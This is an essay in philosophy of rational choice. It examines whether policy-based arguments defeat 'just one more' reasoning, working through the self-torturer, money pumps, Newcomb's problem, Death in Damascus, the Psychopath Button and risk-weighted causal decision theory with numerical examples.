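*A Contextualist Decision Theory* (2021) instead holds that the stakes affect how good an agent's reasoning has to be. It considers a person who can't represent her own preferences without contradiction. In a lottery with an even chance of $10 or $11, she can rationally follow her personal reasons, since little depends on the result. But when she is choosing the best option for her daughter's heart transplant, it would be irrational to rely on those reasons or on a naive rule. She should consult people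 who reason better than she does and follow their advice.

This view also distinguishes the operation from the doodad, but not in a way that helps the saver when the operation's benefit is small. A casual belief that she will hold back later might be good enough for buying a doodad. If her decision about the operation depends on the same belief, she should examine that belief much more carefully.

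## Does the argument work against "just one more"?

The saver can at least point to a difference between her operation and a doodad, but someone who says "just one more" usually has no such difference to point to, because the next cigarette is so much like the last. The policy-based argument should therefore be strongest here, and Quinn's self-torturer is an especially clear test case.

White quotes Quinn's statement of the case, in which the man begins each week by trying any settings he likes on his dial, from 0 to 1000, so he knows how bad 1000 is. The dial then returns to where it was. At every setting he prefers the next one, which feels no different and pays him another $10,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1000. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

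White asks why it is irrational to go all the way to 1000 if each step makes sense and, separately, how it can be rational to stop earlier if the next setting is always better. A policy-based argument easily explains the first, since always advancing leads to 1000 and the agent would rather be at 0. The second is harder to explain this way. If the agent must do the same thing at every setting, he can only end at 0 or 1000, so he should stay at 0 and earn nothing. But White thinks the agent should clearly advance at least a few times.

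A good answer must also allow a step up when it is the only choice. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose work White discusses, consider a self-torturer who gets only one choice, between two neighbouring settings. They hold that he may rationally take the higher setting, whichever two he is offered. So anything wrong with going from 799 to 800 must come from the step's place in a series.

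### A climb of ten steps

In an invented example with a shorter series, a woman starts at setting 0 and can go up one setting at a time to 10, or stop for good at any setting. She prefers the higher of two settings if they are one or two steps apart, and the lower if they are three or more apart. So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, but 0 to 3.

If she looks only at the next step, she always climbs and ends at 10, although she would rather have stopped anywhere from 0 to 7.

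If she has foresight, she can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At 9 she would climb to 10. At 8 she would expect a further step to lead to 10, which is only two steps higher, so she would climb. At 7 she would still expect to end at 10, but that is now three steps higher, so she would stop. The same reasoning settles the rest:

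| Setting | Where climbing would take her | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | Climbs |
| 8 | 10 | Climbs |
| 7 | 10 | Stops |
| 6 | 7 | Climbs |
| 5 | 7 | Climbs |
| 4 | 7 | Stops |
| 3 | 4 | Climbs |
| 2 | 4 | Climbs |
| 1 | 4 | Stops |
| 0 | 1 | Climbs |

She therefore climbs to 1 and stops. If she must instead do the same thing at every step, she ends at 0 or 10, and she prefers 0.

With foresight, she can say at 0, "I can climb one step, because I will stop next time." The fool says the same about his doodad, but in her case it is true. She will stop at 1 because a further step would take her to 4. She will reason the same way at 1 as at 0, but the answer depends on how far she is from the top, so she will decide to climb at 0 and stop at 1.

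Relabelling doesn't help the objector either. Because it preserves the climber's preferences, it can match a setting only with one that she prefers to equally many others. She prefers each of 0, 1 and 2 to eight others, 3 to seven, 4 to six, 5 to five, 6 to four, 7 to three, and each of 8, 9 and 10 to two. Among 0, 1 and 2 she prefers the higher, as she does among 8, 9 and 10, so no two settings match if we include her whole ranking. The objector has to show that the climber goes up for a reason that applies at every setting. This is true of the short-sighted climber, whose only reason is that the next setting is better than the present one.

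Still, backward induction doesn't give her a sensible place to stop. If the climb had eleven steps, she would stop at 2, and if it had twelve, she would never start. It is hard to believe that an extra step at the far end, which she would never get near, could determine whether she starts at all.

### Where should she stop?

The standard advice to the self-torturer is to make a plan and stick to it. A plan distinguishes settings that otherwise seem alike, because he planned to stop at only one of them. It is harder to explain why he should keep to the plan when the next setting is better. According to White, Quinn answers that a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman says it is irrational to abandon a plan if you can foresee that you will regret doing so. Tenenbaum and Raffman are unconvinced. They imagine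 someone who plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind and stops at 26, and they ask what is irrational about that. Neither Quinn's answer nor Bratman's covers White's self-torturer who never made a plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer has a vague project, to live a relatively pain-free life. No single refusal is necessary for it, just as no particular hour of typing is necessary for writing a good book. If he never refuses, he fails in his project, so his choices as a whole are irrational, though no single choice need be. On this view, the policy-based argument shows that he shouldn't always advance, but not that he should stop this week. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that he may refuse the money at any setting, because he has to refuse at some point for his project to succeed.

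White objects that this permission needs limits. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking, and you can either leave your office for a few weeks or stay to work on an article that you could finish just as well at home. You also have to work on the article at some point, but it would be absurd to stay. We could rule this out by requiring you to take an option if it substantially helps one of your projects and neither taking nor passing up the other option would make an appreciable difference to any of them. But that rule would require the self-torturer to take the money every week.

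White's solution keeps the plan-based approach but doesn't require an actual plan. The self-torturer may advance only if the step could have been part of a plan that it would have been rational to adopt at the start. To identify these plans, White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's rule that you should go to the highest setting you prefer to every lower one. The climber prefers 1 to 0, and 2 to both 0 and 1, but she prefers 0 to 3 and every setting above it. So she may climb to 2 and no further. Unlike backward induction, this rule gives the same answer if we add more steps at the top.

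The self-torturer may be unable to tell whether he prefers setting 300 to setting 287. Carlson suggests that he then consider only settings at regular intervals, using the smallest interval at which he finds a definite reversal in his preferences. For example, if he looks at every fiftieth setting, he may find that he prefers 300 to all the lower ones but likes 350 less than some lower one. He should then plan to stop at 300.

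White generalises this into what he calls the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. It applies if you once knew enough to plan for your present situation, you knew or should have known that some plans would be unreasonable, and nothing relevant has changed in a way you couldn't have foreseen. When it applies, you should not do anything that would have belonged only to unreasonable plans, provided a reasonable plan is still open to you.

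This can look like the mistake of counting sunk costs, because the self-torturer has to compare his present setting with ones he can never return to. White defends it with an example. You have promised to buy milk on your way home, but you go to the pub first and the nearby shop closes. If the shop had closed early, the inconvenience of going to a farther one would have excused you. It doesn't excuse you now, because you have to answer for the whole course of action, and "go to the pub and then go home without milk" would have been a plan to break your promise. In the same way, White thinks, a self-torturer who moves from 399 to 400 has to answer for going from 0 to 400.

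Like a policy-based argument, White's rule makes the merit of each step depend on a longer course of action. But it doesn't require the climber to act the same way at every step. She may climb at 0 and at 1 but must stop at 2, although she prefers 3 to 2 just as she preferred 1 to 0.

The rule is less helpful to someone who has already gone too far. White allows that it may then be impossible to say which of the remaining plans is less unreasonable, for instance stopping at 998 or at 999. He thinks the original plans no longer matter in such cases, though he leaves open that the rule might apply again from some later point. If it does, each new start is another "just one more" with larger steps, since a climber who slips to 3 may go on to 5, and if she slips again to 6, she may go on to 8.

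### Is the next step always better?

All these replies accept that the self-torturer can rationally prefer each setting to the one before. So does Chrisoula Andreou in *Choosing Well* (2023). As Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, she holds that agents also sort their options into categories, such as "terrible" and "fantastic", which can have a clear order even if preferences among the options form a cycle. On her view, it is irrational to choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. The self-torturer should therefore stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he will prefer the next setting wherever he stops.

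Budolfson asks what defenders of standard choice theory, which rules out cyclic preferences, could say instead. They can argue that each extra $10,000 is worth less to the self-torturer as he gets richer, while each increase in current does as much harm as the last. So at some point, the increases must start to do him more harm than the extra money does him good. Economists reason the same way about pollution, where the first units may do society more good than harm and later ones do the opposite.

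Suppose, with invented numbers, that the *n*th payment is worth 1,000 − *n* to him and that each step causes him pain equivalent to a loss of 600. The 399th step gains him 1, the 400th makes no difference and the 401st loses him 1. He is 79,800 better off at 400 than at 0, but 100,500 worse off at 1,000 than at 0. On this account, "one more won't hurt" is false once he has reached 400. Someone who judged each step correctly on its own would stop in time without thinking about policies.

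Budolfson also sees a difficulty for this reply. Imagine the self-torturer starts at the best setting, knows it is the best, and can take only one more step before the experiment ends. He would get another $10,000 for a difference in pain that he can't feel. It seems permissible to take the money, even if he would be slightly worse off overall. And if it is permissible to prefer the next setting here, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be permissible at every other setting, in which case his preferences would form a cycle again. *Better than* defends a position that would allow this, on which "better than" is never cyclic even if rational preference sometimes is.

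Budolfson doubts that any of these theories would help someone wearing the device, because nobody can know in advance what it is like to live with that much pain and money. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best setting, then stopping. He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day you may leave with your winnings or stay in. If you stay in on day *n*, you win $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and lose $100 if it isn't. You should stay in until you first lose $100, because you can find the best stopping point only by passing it, and doing so costs only $100.

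### Relying on "I shall stop next time"

Budolfson's advice has two parts, and the self-torturer finds only the first easy. To follow the advice, he must expect that he will stop when the time comes. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White asks when we may rely on predictions of our own free choices. His examples are mostly about people who expect to fail, but several of his distinctions also apply to people who expect to hold back.

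One reason to exclude such predictions is Isaac Levi's claim that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you are deciding whether to get up, the thought that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to get up or to stay there. White accepts this but points out that it concerns only the choice you are making now. The self-torturer can still consider what he will do next week while he decides what to do today.

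The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks that if something is up to you, you should decide it rather than predict it, because otherwise you treat your own conduct as though it were outside your control. White replies that you can recognise that you can't settle a later choice now and still accept that you will be responsible for it. In his example, a woman is thinking of phoning her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once they are talking. She can send an email instead and still accept that she would be to blame for the cruelty.

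Even if the self-torturer answers Marušić by saying that "I shall stop next time" is a decision and not a forecast, he still needs grounds for thinking that he will stop. On a view of intention that Marušić relies on and White grants for the sake of argument, it is irrational to intend something if you believe there is a good chance you won't do it. The climber who uses backward induction has grounds at 0 for thinking that she will stop at 1, because she can state the reasoning that will stop her there. White's self-torturer who just assumes that he will stop has no such grounds, and each week that he goes on gives him more evidence that he won't.

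The opposite forecast can also serve as an excuse. White imagines that his doctor has put him on a strict diet, but he expects to give it up before it does much good, so he sees no point in passing up the pizza at lunch. In another of his examples, Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. Both forecasts may well be true. If we judge choices by their expected value alone, it is hard to fault either choice.

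White answers with what he calls the anti-opportunism constraint, which restricts which reasons can count. Let A be the best course of action, B the second best, and C what you expect to happen if you attempt A. Some reasons for preferring B to C are also reasons for preferring B to A, and A requires you to set these aside. White says that expecting to fail at A doesn't allow these reasons to justify B. Pierre's popularity is such a reason, since loyalty to his friend would require him to give it up. The mother's feelings are not, because they count in favour of a kind phone call as well as an email.

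This helps with the woman who gains 1 from each doughnut but loses 200 if she eats more than ten, and could coherently keep eating once she expected to. Suppose she has had ten doughnuts and expects to eat at every later visit. The loss will then come anyway, so eating now leaves her better off by 1. But the best course is to abstain from now on, which requires her to set aside the pleasure of this doughnut. Under White's constraint, that pleasure can't justify eating it, even if her forecast is correct. The policy-based argument therefore applies here even though none of her beliefs is false.

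If she really will eat a doughnut at every later visit, the constraint leaves her worse off, because abstaining today only deprives her of a doughnut. White concedes the parallel point about Pierre, that a betrayal with some benefit is better than one without any, but he denies that this gives Pierre a good reason to betray his friend now.

White's constraint also allows some people to choose what a demand to act the same way in every situation would recommend. Suppose the climber knows that if she takes the first step, she will go all the way to 10. By White's earlier rule, the best course is to stop at 2. But she may stay at 0 to avoid severe pain, since that is also a reason to stop at 2. So "stay at 0" is sound advice only for someone who can't trust herself to stop.

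How confident she has to be depends on what is at stake. White describes a criminal outside a police station who will probably lose his nerve if he goes in to confess. It may still be right for him to go in, because confessing matters so much and little is lost if he walks out. The climber has less reason to take the risk, since she gains little from two steps up and could end up at 10 if she fails to stop.

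She may also be able to make her forecast more reliable. White's example is Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably start again and would then save $10. Throwing the pack away would help her stop. White is unsure whether rationality requires such acts for any reason beyond their good effects. Still, if someone says that this cigarette is her last but keeps the rest of the pack, we have little reason to believe her.

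### Money pumps and true forecasts

So far, foresight has seemed to protect an agent with cyclic preferences, even if it makes her stop at an odd point. It does the same in the standard money pump. There, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and an exploiter offers to swap her A for C, then C for B, then B for A− (A minus a small fee). With foresight she stops at C, so she can truthfully say that she will trade once and then stop.

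Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that this protection depends on the exploiter giving up when you refuse. Suppose there are three rounds and he repeats any offer you turn down. In the last round you will accept whatever he offers, since nothing follows it. In the second you know that you will trade in the last round whatever you do now, so accepting moves you one place further round the cycle, and you prefer each place to the one before. The same is true in the first round, where refusing means you will trade twice and end with B, while accepting means you will trade three times and end with A−, which you prefer to B. So you accept every offer and end with what you started with, minus the money you paid.

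All your forecasts here are true, so your reasoning isn't self-undermining, and an objector can't accuse you of a false belief about what you will do next time. He can still say that your policy is bad, because refusing every offer would have left you with A. Many temptations are like the persistent exploiter. If White resists a doughnut today, the shop will still be there when he next walks to the train.

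A well-known objection to backward induction is that it assumes you would go on choosing rationally, and expect to do so, even after a choice it condemns as irrational. The climber's reason for stopping at 1 is that a further step would take her to 4. But only a mistake could take her to 2, and if she had just made one, she might doubt that she would stop at 4. Rabinowicz replies that in a short series, a person firmly convinced of her own rationality can treat such a mistake as an isolated slip. This is less plausible in a long series.

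Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their 2020 pump to avoid this objection. You again start with A, but now accepting an offer ends the series. The exploiter first offers you A−, which means he is asking you to give him money. If you refuse, he offers B for A, and if you refuse that too, he offers C for A. You would accept the last offer, because you prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave you with C, and you prefer B to C, so you would accept B. Refusing the first offer would then leave you with B, and you prefer A− to B, so you pay the fee.

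The argument needs only the assumption that you stay rational, and expect to stay rational, after rational choices:

1. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then you are still rational when you get the second.
2. Suppose that it is also rational to refuse the second. Then you will accept the third and end with C. But you prefer B to C, so refusing the second can't be rational after all.
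3. You would therefore accept the second offer and end with B. But you prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer can't be rational either.

If differences of one cent don't affect your preferences, a longer version of this pump can take just over a million dollars from you with its first offer.

You act only once in this pump, so an objector can't complain that you will keep doing the same thing. You pay because you know you would otherwise make a trade you don't want, much as someone might pay to have a tempting dish taken away. The policy of refusing all three offers would leave you with A, but you can't expect to carry it out, because you would prefer C at the last offer.

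Like White's original thought about the doughnut, some money pumps involve no forecast to refute. In Tom Dougherty's version, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss, you start with one unit each of A, B and C. You are then offered the standard trades, and you prefer to accept each one whatever you do about the others. If you accept them all, you end with what you had, minus the fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that Dougherty's pump avoids every problem, because accepting one trade may affect how rationally you choose later.

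In John Cantwell's version, you first choose one of three branches, which lead to a choice between B and A−, between C and B−, or between A and C−. You prefer the option with the fee each time, so you always pay for something that another branch offered for free. The result doesn't depend on treating like choices alike, since you make only one choice after picking a branch. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), reply that you may end up with something better than you started with, so it is unclear that anyone has exploited you.

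Cyclic preferences can also make you stop too early. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) describes a problem in which backward induction leads to a self-defeating result without the disputed assumption about future rationality. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain, you start with A and can trade it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus some money. You prefer what you have to what each trade offers, so you refuse the first, although accepting all three would have made you richer. Here the reasoning "not even one" leads to a bad result, and always trading is the better policy.

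None of this persuades Rabinowicz that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks we should judge preferences by their grounds as well as their results, and he gives an example of good grounds. Walking across a beautiful lawn saves time, and one more crossing never does visible damage, but a large number would ruin the lawn. Someone who cares about both time and the lawn may always prefer one more crossing and still prefer no crossings to a thousand.

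He also compares a person over time to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can charge her to swap x for y, charge him to swap y for z, and charge her again to swap z for x. Neither has cyclic preferences or chooses irrationally, yet together they have paid for what they already had. Rabinowicz thinks it is desirable for a person to have enough self-control to keep to a plan through such a series of choices, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. If he is right, a policy-based argument can show that "always one more" serves a person badly over a lifetime without showing that she made a mistake on any particular day.

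### If the last step is terrible

Suppose setting 10 in the ten-step climb is now worse than every other setting, rather than just the end of a gradual decline, and the woman's other preferences stay the same. If she looks only at the next step, she climbs to 9 and stops. If she uses backward induction, she finds that she would stop at 9, 6, 3 and 0, so she never leaves 0. If she must do the same thing at every step, she also stays at 0.

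The short-sighted woman benefits from the terrible outcome, because nothing else makes her stop. Without it, "I shall stop next time" was false for her at every setting below 9. Now it is true at 8, because at 9 the next step is the one she dreads. It is still false at 7, because at 8 she will want to go on to 9. The uniquely worst outcome therefore stops her at 9 but doesn't prevent the nine steps that took her there from 0, so she would rather not have climbed at all.

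For another hypothetical woman, each setting up to 9 is better than the last and only 10 is terrible, so her preferences contain no cycle.

| | Original climber | Same climber, 10 terrible | Better up to 9, 10 terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next step | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Backward induction | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Same act at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White's rule | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Her best policy is "climb, but stop at 9". If an objector insists that she make the same choice at every point, she can only end at 0 or 10, and she misses out on nine steps that would each have been an improvement. When she says at 8 that she will take one more step and then stop, she is right and can explain why.

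She does need to know which setting is the terrible one. In Budolfson's game with the secret number, going too far cost only $100, so it made sense to continue until that happened. Suppose it costs $5 million instead, and she wants to maximise her expected winnings. If she is still in the game after day 500, 500 possible numbers remain. On day 501 she would win $10,000 in 499 of those cases and lose $5 million in the other. Her expected loss is $20, so she should leave after day 500, although one more day would almost certainly have done her no harm.

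## Does the argument work when the choice has been predicted?

The climber and the self-torturer had to forecast their own later choices. In some problems, another person has already forecast the agent's choice, and what she gets depends on that forecast. She may face such a choice only once, so nobody can object that she will reason the same way next time. But the prediction can play the same role as a next time. If the predictor is reliable, he probably expected whatever her reasoning leads her to do.

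In Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to leave the open box, which holds $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential theorist values taking only the closed box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The evidential theorist therefore takes only the closed box, but a causal theorist still takes both.

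Whether taking both boxes is self-undermining depends on the reason for it. Someone who thinks "the closed box is probably full, so I'll take both and leave with $1,001,000" relies on a belief that becomes improbable once he acts on it. The causal theorist needs no such belief. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, points out that as she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, she also becomes more confident that the closed one is empty, but that this gives her no reason to change her mind. She is as coherent as the woman who expects to eat a doughnut at every visit. An objector can complain only that people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000, while people who take one usually leave with $1,000,000.

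In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes against the complaint that people who take only one end up richer. One-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while two-boxers almost always choose in one that contains $1,000. Spencer and Wells argue that one-boxers are richer because their rooms contain more money, and that they would have been even richer if they had taken both boxes.

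### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that Aleppo was where they were due to meet. Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned this into a decision problem in 1978. In their version, Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead using very reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if he is in the city the book lists for tomorrow. The man knows this and must choose whether to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

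Whether he decides to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, his decision gives him strong evidence that the book lists that city, so the other city looks safer. His reasoning is self-undermining because it relies on a belief about the prediction that becomes improbable when he acts on it. Unlike the fool, who finds out that his forecast was wrong only when he sees the next doodad, this man can find out while he is still deliberating.

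Suppose the book is 90 per cent accurate about both cities. We can then turn the man's situation when he has settled on Damascus into his situation when he has settled on Aleppo by swapping staying in Damascus with going to Aleppo, and "the book lists Damascus" with "the book lists Aleppo", while leaving survival and death unchanged. This swap preserves his preferences and all the probabilities, including the 90 per cent probability that Death will be in the city he has settled on. So if that probability is a good reason to change his mind about Damascus, it is an equally good reason to change his mind about Aleppo.

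Let survival be worth 0 and death be worth −10 in either city. To an evidential theorist, each city is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so she is indifferent between them. Now suppose that dying in Aleppo would be slower and more painful, and is worth −20. Damascus is still worth −9 but Aleppo is worth −18, so she stays in Damascus. Death in Aleppo is now worse than every other outcome. A relabelling has to match the single worst outcome with itself, so we can no longer swap the cities.

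The worst outcome determines the choice here because the book is equally accurate about both cities. Armendt mentions that the book might be more reliable about one of them. If it is right about 90 per cent of people who stay in Damascus but only 40 per cent of those who go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −8, and the evidential theorist goes there even though she could suffer the worse death in Aleppo.

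For a causal theorist, making death in Aleppo worse doesn't remove the instability:

| | Death costs 10 in both cities | Death costs 20 in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on Damascus: value of Damascus | −9 | −9 |
| Settled on Damascus: value of Aleppo | −1 | −2 |
| Settled on Aleppo: value of Damascus | −1 | −1 |
| Settled on Aleppo: value of Aleppo | −9 | −18 |

Once he has settled on a city, the other looks better. Let *q* be his probability that Death will be in Aleppo. In the unequal case, Damascus is worth −10(1 − *q*) and Aleppo is worth −20*q*, so they are equally good when *q* = 1/3. For *q* to be 1/3, he must be about 29 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo. In the equal case, he would have to be 50 per cent confident.

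If death in Aleppo is bad enough, staying in Damascus is stable. When the man has settled on Damascus, he still gives a 10 per cent probability to Death's being in Aleppo. If dying there has a value of −90, going has an expected value of −9, the same as staying. If dying there is any worse than that, he has no reason to leave. So the slightest difference between the two deaths means the cities are no longer alike, but a causal theorist can settle firmly on Damascus only if death in Aleppo is more than nine times as bad as death in Damascus.

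### When what you should do depends on what you expect to do

On causal theory, then, what the man should do can depend on what he thinks he will do. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call this feature Decision Dependence. They use "ought" to mean what people should do given their beliefs, whatever the facts are. In this sense, a hungry guest ought to eat a delicious-looking hors d'oeuvre even if, unknown to her, it contains botulism.

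The man's decision is self-frustrating, because making it gives him evidence that the other choice would be better. A self-reinforcing decision gives the agent evidence in its favour. Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* describes Amelia, who must choose between two envelopes, *a* and *b*. Her fairy godfather put $1 in *a* if he predicted that she would take *a*, or $2 in *b* if he predicted *b*. She is certain that he predicted correctly. If she is 80 per cent confident that she will take *a*, then under causal theory *a* is worth $0.80 and *b* is worth 0.2 × $2 = $0.40, so she takes *a* and gets $1. She does what she expected to do, and her reasoning is not self-undermining. But if she had expected to take *b*, she would have taken it and got $2.

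Gallow defends a rule for choosing between two options that doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. For each option, the agent works out how much better it would look than the other if she had settled on it, and then chooses the option with the higher figure. The figures are 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so Amelia should take *b*. In the unequal version of Death in Damascus, they are −9 − (−2) = −7 for Damascus and −18 − (−1) = −17 for Aleppo, so the man should stay in Damascus and avoid the city where death would be worse. Under this rule, unlike under evidential theory, Newcomb's agent should take both boxes.

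If Amelia knows that she will take *a*, she knows that *a* contains $1 and *b* contains nothing, yet the rule forbids her to take *a*. Gallow replies that ordinary causal theory has the same problem. Suppose Casey's godmother put $1 in the first envelope if she predicted he would take it, and otherwise put $100 in the second. Casey knows, with 99 per cent confidence, that he will take the first. In causal theory, the expected value of the first envelope is $0.99 and that of the second is $1, so he is required to take the second although he knows the first is better. Gallow compares this to buying insurance, which can be rational even if you know you won't need it.

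Armendt defends causal theory without any such addition. On his account, the theory always evaluates options using the agent's current beliefs. If the man notices that Aleppo looks better, he becomes more confident that he will go there, revises his belief about the book and compares the cities again. His preference may switch between the cities at first, but if his adjustments become smaller, he will reach the point where the cities look equally good. He can then break the tie however he likes.

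Causal theorists disagree about whether he has to reach this point before he acts. According to Armendt, Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person would be there from the start, while James Joyce holds that rational people must use all the free information their deliberation gives them, and that doing so will lead them there. Armendt requires neither, because deliberating takes time and it can be rational to stop early and act on the beliefs you have. Someone who recognises this kind of problem can skip the deliberation and "just pick".

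Picking is less satisfactory when one death is worse than the other. Suppose that people in the unequal case go to Aleppo 29 per cent of the time, in line with the beliefs that make the cities equally good, and that the book remains 90 per cent accurate both about those who go and about those who stay. People who pick this way lose about 11.6 on average, while people who always stay in Damascus lose 9. The pickers need not have a false belief when they choose, so an objector can criticise only the results of their policy.

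### The Psychopath Button

In a well-known case by Andy Egan (2007), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. In the version in Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (2025), pressing is worth −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. The probability that he is a psychopath is 90 per cent if he presses and 5 per cent if he doesn't.

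Paul starts out 95 per cent sure that he isn't a psychopath, so under causal theory the value of pressing is 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = 45, and he should press. Once he has decided to press, the value of pressing falls to 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 100 = −890. If he then decides not to press, he can again be fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive once more.

Egan thinks pressing the button is clearly irrational. He objects to causal theory partly on grounds of policy, saying that in such cases it endorses "performing the action that one confidently expects will cause the worse outcome". Armendt answers that this combines a verdict from one moment with a belief from another. Causal theory favours pressing while Paul thinks he is sane and opposes it once he thinks he is a psychopath, so it does not recommend at either moment what he then expects to be worse.

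Armendt adds that people who are sure Paul shouldn't press have followed his reasoning only halfway. They notice that deciding to press undermines the case for pressing, but not that deciding against it undermines the case against. Schwarz draws the same comparison and suggests that perhaps Paul should remain undecided. But Paul sees himself as giving up 890 after deciding to press, and only 45 after deciding not to. Under Gallow's rule, which compares these two amounts, he shouldn't press. Both decisions are self-undermining, so that can't settle which is better. Here it depends on how bad it would be to die.

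Ahmed, who defends evidential theory elsewhere, argues in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't already refute causal theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also concludes that the theory needs no modification.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells add a safe third option to a problem like Paul's. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The Frustrater, a reliable predictor, has put $100 in B if she predicted you would take A, $100 in A if she predicted you would take B, and $50 in each if she predicted you would take the envelope.

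Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and her errors are spread evenly over the other two predictions. To an evidential theorist, each box is worth 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50, so the evidential theorist takes the envelope. A causal theorist never takes it, because the two boxes contain $100 between them whatever the prediction was. Their causal values therefore always add up to $100, and at least one box must be worth $50 or more.

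Spencer and Wells think taking the envelope is the only rational choice, although they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They explain the difference with another example. You can press a white or a black button and get what is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected you not to choose and left the other empty. If you press with your right hand, you get an extra $5, but she is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only half of left-handed ones.

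Pressing with your right hand earns you $5 more, whichever button you press and wherever the money is. But people who press with their right hands average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while people who press with their left average $50. This time, the difference can't be due to richer rooms, because every room contains exactly $105. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand.

They also think that a value can guide your choice only if you can know both which option you will choose and that this option has the highest value. In Newcomb's problem, you can know that you will take both boxes and that this has the highest causal value. You can't know both things in the button case, because once you are confident that you will press white, black looks better. So Spencer and Wells accept the complaint about bad results where causal reasoning undermines itself, but reject it in Newcomb's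 problem, where it doesn't.

It doesn't follow that you should always avoid self-undermining choices. In an example by Brian Skyrms that they discuss, a reliable predictor has placed money under three shells:

| | Under J | Under K | Under L |
|---|---|---|---|
| She predicted J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| She predicted K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She predicted L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If you decide on K, L looks better, and vice versa. J is the only choice that still looks best once you have made it, but it will probably get you $1, while K or L will probably get you $9.

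A later problem by Spencer, which Solomon discusses, first has the agent choose between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she will face the Frustrater. A causal theorist expects that in the second room she would take one of the boxes and that the Frustrater would have predicted this, leaving her with about $7.50. She therefore takes the $35, although she could have gone into the second room and taken the $40. Like the agent who pays the exploiter's fee to prevent a worse trade, she gives up money because she accurately predicts her own behavior.

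### Can risk aversion explain these cases?

Solomon thinks that people prefer the envelope because they dislike risk, and that causal theorists can allow for this. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the value of an option is the value of its worst outcome plus the possible improvements on that outcome, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the improvement's probability. In Solomon's examples, the weight is the square of the probability, so a 50 per cent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25 per cent.

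Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, and a 25 per cent chance for each box. Each box then offers a 75 per cent chance of at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. Its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, which is less than the envelope's 40. Without the risk weighting, each box would be worth 50. If you keep deliberating until all three options look equally good, you end up about 85 per cent confident that you will take the envelope, whereas a risk-neutral causal theorist ends up certain that she won't take it.

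The same weighting is enough to make pressing a bad choice for Paul. Even when he is 95 per cent sure that he isn't a psychopath, pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25. He therefore starts with a reason not to press, and once he has decided not to, he has no reason to reconsider. Solomon doesn't conclude that Paul should never press, since it would be irrational to refuse every risk of death, however small the risk and whatever the gain.

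As Solomon points out, risk aversion can't help in the original Death in Damascus, because both cities carry the same risk of the same worst outcome. It does help when death is worse in Aleppo. With Solomon's weighting, the cities are equally good when the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo is about 0.27, instead of 1/3. He can settle firmly on Damascus if death in Aleppo has a disutility of a little over 52, whereas without the weighting it had to be more than 90. The weighting gives the worst outcome more influence, but that outcome still has to be several times as bad as the alternative to end the instability.

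Solomon also considers a case of Ahmed's in which the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Dying has a value of −10 in either city, so the coin, which gives him an even chance of survival, is worth −5. An evidential theorist would pay up to 4 to use it. But when the cities look equally good to a causal theorist, each is also worth −5, so a causal theorist has no reason to pay for the coin. Solomon finds this acceptable because the coin is as likely to send the man away from safety as towards it.

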